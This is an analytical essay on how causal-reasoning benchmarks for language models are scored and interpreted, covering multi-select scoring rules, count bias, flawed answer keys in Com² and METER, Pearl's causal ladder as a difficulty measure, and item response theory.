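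On 42 of the development questions, none of the 14 models matched the answer key exactly. The models chose 1.2 options per question on average, while the keys listed 2.4. In 18 of these, they chose one link of a causal chain and left out the others. In 11, they chose the most immediate cause and left out an earlier condition, for example choosing Britain's vote to leave the European Union but not the holding of the referendum. In nine, they chose the most dramatic cause. When asked why Lebanon's prime minister resigned after the Beirut explosion, all 14 chose the explosion that killed 200 people and left out the destruction of medical infrastructure.

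Karafyllis and colleagues interpret these patterns as biases that the models share. The task's instruction to name direct causes may partly explain them. A model that names only the last cause in a chain is following that instruction, and the answer key is arguably inconsistent if it also includes earlier causes.

The team instructed the models to avoid multi-step causal chains and to select several options only if each was "individually sufficient" to cause the event, which pushed them in the same direction. In the traffic example, the town might have coped with either the broken lights or the flooded streets alone, and only the combination brought it to a standstill. Neither cause would then be sufficient, so a model that followed the prompt would have no good reason to name both. The count of 1,389 to 52 is therefore good evidence about these models with this prompt, but it doesn't show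 how many causes they would name if asked for all of them.

Zhou and colleagues, using a different model and prompt, set out to correct a tendency to select too many answers. This also suggests that models do not always select too few.

### CausalProbe-M and the meaning of a partial match

Chi and colleagues scored four models on CausalProbe-M by exact match and by partial match, which allows a model to leave out right options but not to choose a wrong one. All four did poorly under exact match. Under partial match, accuracy was about 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 85% for Claude 3 Opus.

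Partial match appears to give full credit to any answer without a wrong option. If so, it is even more lenient than the AER rule towards missing causes, and a model that always named one true cause would score 100%. The gap between a model's two scores is then the share of questions on which it chose only right options but not all of them.

Chi and colleagues found it encouraging that the models rarely made false positive errors (accepting a false cause), but the scores don't support this claim very well. About a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 15% of Claude 3 Opus's failed under partial match, which means they contained a wrong option or were empty, if those are the only ways to fail. Both models are now old, but the same check works for any model with a partial-match score.

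### Knowing how many options are right

Some of these difficulties are not specific to causal reasoning. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui et al., 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 multi-select questions about reading comprehension, news, events, toxic comments, biomedicine and law. Each question has at least two right answers, and the models are told this in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, 41.8%, and GPT-4.1 had the highest Jaccard index, 75.2%.

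Most of the large difference between the two figures is to be expected, because the questions have about nine options on average. A model that judged each of nine options correctly 91% of the time, independently of the others, would get all nine right only 43% of the time (0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43). With four options, the same model would score 69%. Exact-match scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, even if the individual judgements are equally hard.

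Xu and colleagues identify two biases that make models do worse on these questions. The first is selection bias, a tendency to favor or avoid certain letters regardless of what the option says. Even the Gemini model that did best on this measure was less likely to find a right answer when it was labeled M. The second is count bias, a tendency to choose the wrong number of options, usually too few. No model chose the right number on more than 48% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B chose 1.1 too few options on average. Nearly 90% of the options it chose were right, but its exact-match score was 18%.

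To see how much count bias matters, the researchers told three models how many options were right. Average exact match rose from 33% to 54%. This rise probably overstates the effect of count bias, because the number is also a hint. For a question with nine options, knowing that exactly three are right reduces the possible answers from 502 to 84, which would help even someone who was guessing. Even when told the number, the models still failed on almost half of the questions, so they often chose the wrong options as well as the wrong number of them. Telling them only the average number of right answers across the test lowered average exact match to 27%.

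Com² may have a similar problem. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, scored 12% on the main decision questions, while the larger Gemma2-27B scored 60%. On an item like the one about the balloon, picking one option at random would earn 17% on average. A score below that is more likely to come from the answer format or a habit of choosing too many options than from a lack of commonsense knowledge. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models handle multi-select questions badly until they are trained on them.

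### Asking yes or no for each option

A test maker can avoid requiring the model to judge how many options are correct by asking about each one separately: did the flooding help cause the traffic jam, yes or no? The answers show how often the model accepts a real cause and how often it accepts a false one. These two rates are easy to interpret, and they are better than a single accuracy figure because most options are wrong. On AER's training and development questions, a model that always answered no would be right about 61% of the time.

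The two figures also help to explain a fall in exact match. Suppose a model accepts 80% of real causes and 10% of false ones, and judges each option independently. If a program assembles its yes answers into a set, exact match on a four-option question would be:

one right option: 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58

two right options: 0.8² × 0.9² ≈ 0.52

three right options: 0.8³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.46.

The exact-match score falls as the number of causes rises, even though the model judges each cause equally well and never has to decide how many to name. A lower score on questions with several causes therefore does not prove count bias.

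The way a question is asked can greatly affect the score. When Xu and colleagues told models to examine the options one by one within a single prompt, exact match fell slightly, from 33.0% to 30.5%, and the models chose even fewer options. The researchers also asked seven small open models a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Compared with choosing every option whose letter had a high enough probability, this raised exact match for Phi-3 from 3% to 25%. But a small version of DeepSeek R1 fell from 9% to 0.1% because it answered yes far too often. It accepted 90% of the right options, but only 40% of the options it accepted were right. Separate questions can thus lead models to choose too many options instead of too few. They also required about nine times as many calls to the model.

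Judging each option separately contributed to Terao and Tachioka's 0.91 on AER, but it doesn't guarantee a high score. *Evidence Guided Abductive Scoring with Option Conditioned Retrieval and Constrained LLM Evaluation* (Ayandosu and Aryal, 2026) describes a Howard University system that scores each option using only the evidence retrieved for that option. The leaderboard lists a Howard University team at 0.53, presumably with this system or a similar one. A possible weakness of this design is that evidence against one cause may be in a document about another.

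The most informative design would use both formats on the same items. If a model answers yes to both the lights and the flooding, but picks only the lights from the full list, it has recognised both causes and stopped too early. If it rejects the flooding in both formats, it has probably misjudged that cause. Test makers could also ask for a probability for each option instead of a yes or no. They could then work out the model's best answer under any of the five rules, and check whether the options it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

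Asking about each option separately suits AER, whose annotators also judged each possible cause on its own. This format is much less suitable for COPA, where the wrong option is often possible but less plausible than the right one, so a model that answers yes to both has not necessarily made a mistake.

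## Inferring reasoning depth and breadth

Benchmark makers often compare scores across question types to find out what a model is good and bad at. Xiong and colleagues do this with the main part of Com², on which they tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, and the range across all 16.

| Question type | GPT-4o | Lowest score | Highest score |
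|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.6 | 68.2 | 83.6 |
| Transition | 48.4 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| Intervention | 32.2 | 24.2 | 34.0 |

These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But inferring abilities from scores works the same way for any model.

Xiong and colleagues take the high direct scores as a sign that the models' reasoning is deep enough. They conclude from the low transition scores that models have trouble with long dependencies, where a late event depends on one several steps earlier. They attribute the low intervention scores to limited breadth, meaning that the models fail to consider unlikely courses of events. In the abstract, they say only that language models "struggle in reasoning depth and breadth".

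### The same length, different scores

The two conclusions about depth conflict. Direct and transition questions both start from the first event of a five-event chain, and the intended answer to both is the last event. If a score of 80.6% shows that GPT-4o can follow four links, a score of 48.4% on chains of the same length can't show that four links are too many for it. Something other than chain length must explain the 32-point difference.

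The wrong options are a likely cause of the lost points. In a transition question, they include the endings of broken chains, such as swimming in the sea leading to dehydration. Rejecting these endings is a useful skill, but it depends more on checking how well the links fit together than on the number of links. Faulty items may also account for some of the lost points.

The direct scores are also weak evidence of reasoning depth, because a model can compare each option with the first event without working through the events in between.

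Test makers could check how much the wrong options affect accuracy by writing two sets of them for each causal chain, one like those in direct questions and one like those in transition questions. If accuracy falls by 30 points when only the wrong options change, the transition score should not count as a measure of reasoning depth.

### The argument about breadth

The conclusion about breadth depends on a short argument:

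1. The right answer to an intervention question is the ending of an unlikely chain.
2. A model that weighs unlikely chains will choose that ending.
3. The models seldom choose it.
4. So the models seldom weigh unlikely chains.

The scores clearly support the third step. A model that guessed among four options would score 25% on average, and with 500 questions it would land between about 21% and 29% in 95% of cases. GPT-4o did better than that, but not by much. If it knew the answer to a share *x* of the questions and guessed the rest, then:

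*x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ 4 = 0.322, so *x* ≈ 0.10.

Larger models had surprisingly little advantage. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 32.8%, slightly more than GPT-4o. The 16 scores span about 10 points, and 16 equally good models would be expected to span about 7 by chance if their errors were independent. The intervention questions therefore hardly separate the models. Either every model of the period weighed unlikely events about equally badly, or the questions have a problem that affects every model.

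Such a problem would arise in the first step of the argument, because the instructions for writing these questions contradict each other. If gpt-4o-mini had followed all of them, the likely and less likely chains would end in the same event, which would be both a correct and an incorrect answer.

Suppose a woman forgets to charge her phone, and a flatmate bangs on her door at seven. If the causal chains from these two events end differently, the right answer might be that she catches her train, and a model that overlooks the flatmate will wrongly say she misses it. If both chains end with a missed train, perhaps because she and the flatmate get into an argument, a model that overlooks the flatmate will answer correctly, while one that considers the knock and infers that she catches the train will be wrong. Low scores on this second kind of question would, if anything, suggest breadth.

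The second step can fail even if the key is consistent, because an interruption may lead to several new courses of events. In the printed question about a meteor shower, a person who suddenly becomes interested in astronomy enrolls in an astrophysics course. Buying a telescope or joining an astronomy club would be at least as natural. If three of a question's four options are about equally plausible, even a perfect reasoner would match the key only about a third of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o did.

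Even if every answer key were perfect, these questions could not show whether a model would think of the unlikely ending on its own. That ending is already among the options, so the model only has to accept it.

### A real weakness or an unclear key

How bad would the key have to be to account for the low scores by itself? Suppose GPT-4o is really as good at intervention questions as at direct ones, and that when it makes a mistake, it picks one of the other three options at random. With a share *w* of wrong keys, its score would be:

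0.806 × (1 − *w*) + 0.065 × *w* = 0.322, so *w* ≈ 0.65.

About two-thirds of the answer keys would have to be wrong. That is far too many to come from occasional errors by gpt-4o-mini, but contradictory instructions could affect every question of this type. The human check of Com² doesn't rule this out, because the annotators could see the causal graphs.

Some answer keys may be wrong, and the models may also have a real weakness. Three checks on a sample of intervention questions would help separate these two causes.

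| Check | Expected if the models are weak | Expected if the key is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree on a new key without seeing the old one | The keys mostly match, and the models' scores stay low | The keys often differ, and the scores rise under the new one |
| People answer with only the question and the options | They score far above the models | They score about as low as the models, or disagree with each other |
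| Researchers count which wrong options the models choose | Mostly the usual ending of the interrupted chain | Often some other option, and the same one across many models |

A hundred questions would be enough for a first answer. The margin of error on a human score would be at most 10 points either way, much smaller than the gap between 80% and 35%.

The third check is the quickest, since anyone who kept the models' answers could do it in an afternoon, and it might also be the most revealing. If the usual ending is among the wrong options, a model that overlooked every interruption would choose it every time and score 0%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. Scores near 25% are therefore not quite what we would expect from narrow reasoning. A model could still score near 25% if it overlooked most interruptions and handled the rest well, but only its choices would show that.

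Xiong and colleagues report that further training can reduce the models' difficulties with Com². That improvement would not show whether the models had learned to reason more deeply or broadly, because a model can also learn the patterns in an odd answer key.

### Intervention questions with much higher scores

*MDC-Bench* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later test from the same laboratory, gives a very different picture. The model DeepSeek wrote its 8,422 questions from academic papers in seven fields, including medicine, engineering and the arts. In the paper's example of an intervention, a salty diet raises blood pressure and with it the risk of heart disease, and taking medicine for high blood pressure lowers that risk. The right answer is the ordinary result of the intervention and need not be unlikely.

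Of the two models tested on both benchmarks, Gemma2-9B scored 26.4% on the intervention questions in Com² and 80.7% on those in MDC-Bench, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.8% and 82.9%. All 17 models tested on MDC-Bench also did better on intervention questions than on plain causal reasoning questions, the reverse of the order in Com². If we interpreted the MDC-Bench scores the way Xiong and colleagues interpreted their Com² scores, we would conclude that models are better at breadth than at depth.

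The comparison is imperfect because MDC-Bench gives the model some background on the topic, and its wrong options may be too easy to reject, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In a printed question about using artificial intelligence to catalogue library books, the right answer is more efficient information management, and one wrong option is the elimination of unequal access to information worldwide. MDC-Bench may therefore overstate the models' ability. Still, the gap of 50 points or more makes it hard to attribute the low Com² scores to a general inability to handle interventions.

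MDC-Bench also has "compound" interventions, in which several things happen at once. For example, the person takes the medicine but keeps eating salty and fatty food, and the risk of heart disease stays high. Every model did worse on these than on single interventions, usually by 3 to 9 points. Compound interventions are closer to testing breadth in the ordinary sense, since the model has to weigh opposing influences. A test maker could add a third and fourth influence and see how far accuracy falls.

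### Accuracy at matched lengths

Wang and colleagues also took a step towards measuring depth by comparing chains of length four or less with longer ones. On causal reasoning questions, all 17 models scored lower on the long chains, by 2 to 7 points (4.4 on average). On intervention questions, 11 of the 17 scored slightly higher on the long chains. The long and short chains come from different papers on different subjects, so part of the difference could be due to the subject.

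*SCoRE* (2025) covers a much wider range, with 100,000 commonsense questions in Chinese and English whose chains have 2 to 11 steps. The best model of the time scored 69.8% overall and 47.9% on the hard set. The paper attributes many errors to rare knowledge, logical inconsistency and reading too much into simple questions. Rare knowledge and over-reading can also cause errors on short chains, so the overall score doesn't measure depth either.

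Asking about each link in a causal chain separately can help distinguish missing knowledge from difficulty with longer chains. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) reports accuracy on both the full chain and its sub-questions. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and even the best models averaged below 75% on multi-step questions. All models did better on the sub-questions, and the paper concludes that the hard part is combining the intermediate answers.

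That conclusion requires comparing accuracy on whole chains with the share of chains for which the model got every link right, rather than with accuracy on single links. A model that gets each link right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all four links of a chain right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), so it would do worse on whole chains than on single links even if it combined its answers perfectly. If a model knows that a flat phone means no alarm, that no alarm means oversleeping, and so on to the missed train, but still gets the whole question wrong, it has trouble combining the links. If it gets a link wrong, the problem is more likely to be knowledge.

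The number of questions at each length also limits how small a decline a test can detect. Islam and colleagues tested chains of up to 128 if-then rules, with 20 trials per length. Even when a model answers all 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends down to 84%. Twenty trials are enough to detect a collapse, but not a decline of a few percentage points like the one in MDC-Bench.

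### Counting the alternatives a model finds

The most direct way to measure breadth is to ask a model for alternatives and count how many different good ones it finds. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with small causal graphs. It tells the model what happens when single nodes of a hidden graph are disturbed, for example that disturbing C changes B. Several graphs usually fit such observations. *HypoSpace* lists all the graphs that fit, then asks the model for that many proposals, letting it see its earlier ones.

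Chen and colleagues calculated the share of proposals that fitted the observations (validity) and the share of the list that the model found (recovery). The table gives results for graphs with six nodes and for a larger version in which 160 graphs fitted the observations. They ran the larger version only on the three strongest models.

| Model | Validity, six nodes | Recovery, six nodes | Validity, 160 graphs | Recovery, 160 graphs |
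|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 6.7% | – | – |

A test that asked for a single graph would have given the first three models nearly full marks at both sizes. Only recovery shows that they missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the possibilities in the larger version. For comparison, a program that picked from the 160 graphs at random 160 times, with no memory of its earlier picks, would find about 63% of them:

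1 − (1 − 1/160)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.63.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only a little better than this, and Grok-4 did worse.

In another *HypoSpace* task, models proposed logical formulas for how genes interact. In one experiment, none of the seven models found any of the more complex formulas until the researchers asked for formulas at each level of complexity in turn. Four models then found some, and Grok-4 found 17% of them. Extra attempts did not reliably help. With three times as many, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery fell by 10 points. So stopping too soon does not fully explain the missing alternatives. This pattern resembles the narrowness that Xiong and colleagues suspected, though it concerns abstract formulas rather than everyday events.

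Nobody can list every possible cause of a missed train, so a commonsense version would need a reference list. Doctors use a similar list, called a differential diagnosis, of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, used 302 published medical cases with lists written by people. A model could give up to seven diagnoses per attempt. Its score was the share of the list it covered across up to five attempts, so repeating a diagnosis did not raise the score.

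The researchers compared four models at several settings on this task and four others, including software repair. In four of the five tasks, including diagnosis, the leader after one attempt had lost its lead after the full number of attempts. A model that is best at giving one good answer may therefore be the wrong choice for someone who wants other possible explanations. The method's weakness is that it scores answers against a fixed list, so a sound diagnosis that the human writers didn't think of gets no credit. This would happen very often with everyday causes, and people would have to judge the answers that aren't on the list.

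*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) describes a task that could measure both depth and breadth. A model receives a cause and an effect and must write every possible chain of events between them. The prompt contains no sample answers, because these could influence the number and length of the chains. The number of distinct, sound chains could measure breadth. Chain length would be a poorer measure of depth, because a model can lengthen a chain by splitting the same events into smaller steps.

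By comparison, AER's multi-select questions test breadth only within narrow limits, because Cao and colleagues list just four options.

### Pairs with and without the unusual event

Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model accounts for an unusual event if they come in pairs. For example, one version says only that a woman forgot to charge her phone, and the other adds that her flatmate bangs on the door at seven. Both versions have the same four options, but the right answer changes from missing the train to catching it. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, which it would do about 6% of the time by guessing (1/4 × 1/4). A model that ignores the flatmate fails the second version, and one that always prefers the surprising ending fails the first. Com² has no such pairs, so its intervention score can't be used to distinguish these two habits from each other or from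 errors in the answer key.

A third version should add something irrelevant, such as a flatmate who waters the plants at seven. Otherwise a model could score well by changing its answer whenever the question mentions an extra event. In *DERELAB*, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer more than a third of the time when the new information was irrelevant, while GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time.

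GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem in another part of the same test, which uses general rules that hold unless an exception comes up. It was right about 97% of the time when new information supported its earlier answer, but when new information overturned that answer, it correctly changed the answer in only 3.5% of cases. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points between the two situations, which shrank to less than 1 point with extended reasoning switched on. This kind of failure can therefore depend as much on a model's settings as on which model it is.

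*DERELAB* also asks whether each new fact strengthens or weakens the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakens" in 95.4% of the cases where it should have changed its answer, but changed it in only 20.3%. A Com² question would not distinguish such a model from one that had never detected the interruption. In the flatmate example, test makers could ask both whether the knock makes a missed train less likely and whether she misses it. They should vary the order, because Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the strengthen-or-weaken question fell from 97% to 26% when the researchers put that question first. The items consist of made-up words and the study has no human scores, so people might find some of them hard too.

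Islam and colleagues found a similar contrast between following a chain and detecting a break in it. In one part of their test, the chain has only five links, but a separate statement denies an event in the middle, so the expected answer is "Indeterminate". Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning scored close to zero, although most of the models tested had handled far longer chains without trouble. However, the prompt doesn't specify "Indeterminate" as the answer when statements conflict, so some models may have detected the conflict but misinterpreted the instructions.

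In Com², gpt-4o-mini decided which everyday events count as unusual. That is risky, because *Hey, guess what* (2026) reports that language models mostly disagree with people about which events are typical. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that models' predictions do not reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones. A chain that a model labels unlikely may therefore strike people as ordinary or impossible. Test makers should have people rate how likely each ending is with and without the unusual event, and keep only the pairs in which the event changes which ending people think most likely.

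## Setting difficulty levels

A question can count as hard because of how it was built, because people often get it wrong, or because models do. A question can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. "Would the glass have broken if it had been made of steel?" is a counterfactual, the highest level of Pearl's three-level causal hierarchy, yet a small child could answer it. Benchmark makers often assign difficulty levels before testing any models, so readers need to check whether the "hard" questions are harder in practice and, if so, why.

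### Hard by construction

Pearl ranks his three kinds of question on a ladder, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that each step up requires stronger assumptions or more data. Records of past mornings are enough to answer a question about association. A question about intervention also requires an experiment or a causal graph, and a counterfactual question requires facts about one particular morning as well.

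Pearl's ladder of causation ranks questions by the information needed to answer them from data. People and models taking a commonsense test answer from general knowledge instead, and Pearl's theory doesn't imply that questions on the top rung are the hardest to answer that way.

The number of reasoning steps can also be a poor measure of difficulty, because a long routine calculation can be easier than a short one that needs a clever idea. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of steps in mathematics problems with their difficulty for thousands of language models. The correlation was 0.49 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 for MATH, a set of competition problems.

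When difficulty is set by how items are constructed, testers know what each item was meant to require and have a possible explanation if scores fall. They still need evidence from the scores that the items are harder.

### Human errors and model errors

Human error rates help a tester judge whether a model answered wrongly because of its own weakness or because the question was demanding or unclear. But they are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues found mostly weak correlations, and some negative ones, between model difficulty and human-based measures such as school grade.

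To estimate difficulty from models' errors, researchers often use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

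Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a simple count of failures can mislead, because a failure by a strong model suggests a harder item than a failure by a weak one. This matters most when different models have answered different items. If every model has answered every item, the simple formula ranks the items in the same order as their failure counts.

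A longer version of the formula suits multiple-choice tests better:

P(right) = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The floor c allows for guessing and is about 0.25 with four options. The slope a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that when the slope is low, even some strong models fail the item. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the answer key.

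When even the best models score low on a benchmark, this is often a sign of errors in the answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks to look for items on which stronger models were less likely to give the keyed answer. Of the items they flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 judged the items, drawing on the opinions of several strong models. A "hard" tier made up of the items that models most often miss will therefore include many of a test's faulty items.

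Such a tier is also circular, because the models used to select it are guaranteed to score low on it. Testers can avoid this by sorting the items with one set of models and testing another. Kordi and colleagues checked their ranking on Qwen3 models that were not used to produce it, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of items to the hardest.

Researchers disagree about how many models this takes. Kordi and colleagues used more than 4,000 for each data set. Sun and colleagues used 12 for most of theirs and found the results stable when they left one model out. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. If 8 of the 16 models tested on Com² answer an item correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar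 models that would do so is 28% to 72%. That interval is too wide to rank single items, though the uncertainty matters less for the average of several hundred items.

### Counterfactuals in Com²

Xiong and colleagues expected counterfactual questions to be the hardest in Com² because they are at the top of the ladder. In the main part, GPT-4o scored 68.8% on counterfactual questions and 32.2% on intervention questions. All 16 models did better on counterfactual questions than on decision, transition or intervention questions.

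The researchers suggest that models learn enough hypothetical reasoning from their training texts, which is plausible because novels, history books and sports reports are full of "what if" and "if only". But the scores can't confirm this, because the two sets of questions differ in much more than their rung. The intervention questions have contradictory instructions and doubtful answer keys, whereas the printed counterfactual question, about a coin in zero gravity, has wrong options that are easy to reject.

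The coin question also seems to belong on the intervention rung rather than the counterfactual rung, since *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) places hypothetical questions such as "Would y happen if I did x?" there. If many of the other counterfactual items are similar, the 37-point gap is largely between two sets of intervention questions.

Scores don't always fall from one rung of the ladder to the next, even when the rungs are properly defined. *Caliper* (2026) gives results for five models on the commonsense part of CLadder, where the answers can be calculated. The average was 50.8% for association, 61.8% for intervention and 56.0% for counterfactuals. The questions are yes-or-no, so the models were practically guessing on association, supposedly the easiest rung. Replacing the variable names with anonymous ones lowered the intervention score by 7.6 points and the counterfactual score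 by only 2.7, so much of the difference between these two rungs came from familiar variable names.

### One passage for the whole ladder

*METER* offers a fairer comparison, because each of its 4,145 passages has a question from every rung. One question, called causal discovery, asks for a cause or effect described in the passage. Another asks what will happen if someone takes a new action, and a third asks what would have happened if a past event had been different. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and people edited them. The table gives percent accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples. The human figures come from five students who each answered a random sample of 100 items.

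| Who answered | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

Every model scores lower at each higher level of the ladder, while people lose less than 5 points in total. The higher levels also separate models that the lowest level does not. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B are practically tied on discovery but 18 points apart on the other two levels. These results are much better evidence for using the ladder to set difficulty than Com² provides.

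The rungs still differ in some ways. Questions on the upper two are longer, averaging about 27 and 26 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 19 for discovery. More importantly, the answer to a discovery question is an event in the passage, whereas Gemini made up the outcomes of the interventions and counterfactuals. Moving up from discovery therefore also changes the task from reading to prediction. In one experiment, the researchers blocked the direct flow of information from the relevant sentences to the answer options in the earlier layers of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on discovery questions fell from 83% to 58% but hardly changed on the others.

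Intervention and counterfactual questions are more alike in length, but Gemini received different instructions for them. An intervention answer had to logically extend the facts in the passage, while a counterfactual had to be "imaginative" and its answer had to give an "insightful inference". Insightful answers are usually harder to predict than logical ones.

One published example is a question about what would have happened if the Pope had addressed Aimery, a medieval ruler of Cyprus, only as "Lord of Cyprus". The answer marked correct is that Aimery would have had to offer the new Catholic archdiocese greater concessions. One of the options marked wrong, that he would have sought a royal title from the Holy Roman Emperor, is at least as plausible, and the passage doesn't settle which is right.

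About half of Gemini 3 Flash's counterfactual errors were "unfounded" options, which the passage neither states nor implies. The researchers conclude that models become less faithful to the passage on the upper rungs. But if the right answers to some questions also go beyond the passage, a model can't use faithfulness to tell them from the wrong ones. The human score of 91% suggests that most of the right answers can be worked out, so such questions probably explain only part of the decline.

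The discovery question about the same passage has a plain error in its answer key. The question is why Aimery adopted the title of king around April or May 1196, and the keyed answer is that the Pope called him king in a letter that December. The letter is a historian's reason for believing that Aimery already had the title, but it can't have caused him to adopt it months earlier. The option that his adoption of the title led to the letter has cause and effect in the right order, but it is marked wrong.

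A filter may have let in more errors like this one. To stop models from answering from memory, the researchers kept only pairs of events that three leading models labelled as having no causal link when they weren't given the passage. That removes well-known causes, but it also favours pairs that have no causal link at all. People checked the pairs afterwards but evidently missed some mistakes.

### The detective stories

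For the hard part of Com², Xiong and colleagues used over 400 detective stories in which annotators had already marked the key clue. They reasoned that interwoven clues require more complex combinations of reasoning than a causal chain does. The hard part has 418 questions of each of three types: decision, intervention and counterfactual.

They report that nearly all the models have a higher average on the main part than on the hard part, but their table shows this for only 10 of the 16. The two averages also cover different types of question, because only the main part includes direct and transition questions. Most models score around 80% on direct questions, which raises their main average. The next table leaves out both direct and transition questions.

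| Question type | Main, average of 16 models | Hard, average of 16 models | Models scoring higher on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 52.3 | 39.0 | 5 |
| Intervention | 30.6 | 50.6 | 16 |
| Counterfactual | 67.6 | 71.5 | 14 |
| All three | 50.1 | 53.7 | 10 |

On the question types that both parts share, 10 of the 16 models score higher on the "hard" part than on the main part. GPT-4o, for example, scores 59.7% on the hard part and 55.8% on the main part. Four of the 16 models have practically the same score on both. If those four are counted as ties, seven models score higher on the hard part and five score lower. Decision questions are the only shared type on which most models score lower in the hard part.

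Sun and colleagues describe the general problem that an average score depends on how many easy and hard questions a test contains. Suppose two models both score 90% on easy questions, but one scores 60% on hard questions and the other 30%. If 80% of the questions are easy, the models are 6 points apart, at 84% and 78%. If 80% are hard, they are 24 points apart, at 66% and 42%. Reporting a separate score for each question type avoids this problem.

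Even the comparison by type does not isolate reasoning, because so much else changes between the two parts.

| Feature | Main | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chains of events written by gpt-4o-mini | Published detective stories |
| Length of printed items | One or two sentences | A summary of the crime and five to eight facts |
| Typical question | What will happen? | Who did it? |
| Options in printed items | Four, or six for decision | Four or five |
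| Familiarity | New questions about everyday events | Stories that models may have read in training |

The hard part also uses "intervention" to mean the key clue to the crime, rather than an event that interrupts a causal chain. Finding a footprint in the snow changes what the detective knows but not who stole the coronet, so by Pearl's definition it is an observation and belongs on the lowest rung of his ladder of causation. The rise from 30.6% to 50.6% is therefore between scores on two different tasks.

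Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models do well on these questions because they have memorised the stories, which may well be true of famous ones. But the low scores on the main intervention questions also need explaining, and faulty answer keys could account for some of the gap. The list of suspects in the hard intervention questions also includes "None of the above", which is never correct because the instructions require the answer to be the criminal. A model that learned to ignore it would have one fewer option to consider.

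### Reasoning models and "overthinking"

Xiong and colleagues compared four models trained to reason at length with the general models they were based on. They found that the reasoning models usually scored lower on the main part but higher on the hard part, and concluded that the advantage of reasoning models grows with task difficulty. The table shows the reasoning model's score minus the general model's, in percentage points.

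| Reasoning model and its base | Main, average | Main, decision | Hard, average | Hard, decision | Hard, intervention | Hard, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-O1, LLaMA-3.1-8B | −7.7 | −16.4 | +8.3 | +24.9 | +3.1 | −3.1 |
| Marco-o1, Qwen2-7B | −6.0 | −17.5 | +8.1 | +34.5 | −3.8 | −6.5 |
| R1-distilled, LLaMA-3.1-8B | −3.4 | −1.5 | +9.1 | +22.6 | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-32B | −4.0 | −5.3 | −2.8 | +11.6 | −10.5 | −9.3 |

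Open-O1's 8.3-point lead over LLaMA-3.1-8B on the hard part comes entirely from the multi-select decision questions, where it scored 62.5% to LLaMA's 37.6%. Its gain on one of the other two question types cancels out its loss on the other. But on the decision questions in the main part, Open-O1 scored 41.7%, below LLaMA's 58.0%. All four reasoning models did worse than their base models on the hard counterfactual questions.

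The reasoning models had no advantage on the main intervention questions, which have the lowest scores in the benchmark. Open-O1 and LLaMA-3.1-8B both scored 30.4%, and the other three reasoning models scored slightly lower than their base models. This doesn't fit the idea that reasoning models have a greater advantage on harder tasks.

Another possible explanation is the scoring rule, which gives no credit on a decision question if any chosen option is wrong. In the printed item about the runaway bride, one wrong option is nearly as sensible as the three right ones. A model that picks all four scores 0, while a more cautious model that picks only two right ones scores 0.67. In the main item about the balloon trip, the right options are obvious, so the same caution would only lose credit. If reasoning models choose fewer options, they could gain on one part and lose on the other without being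 any better or worse at causal reasoning. This is a guess, but anyone with the models' answers could test it by counting how many options they chose.
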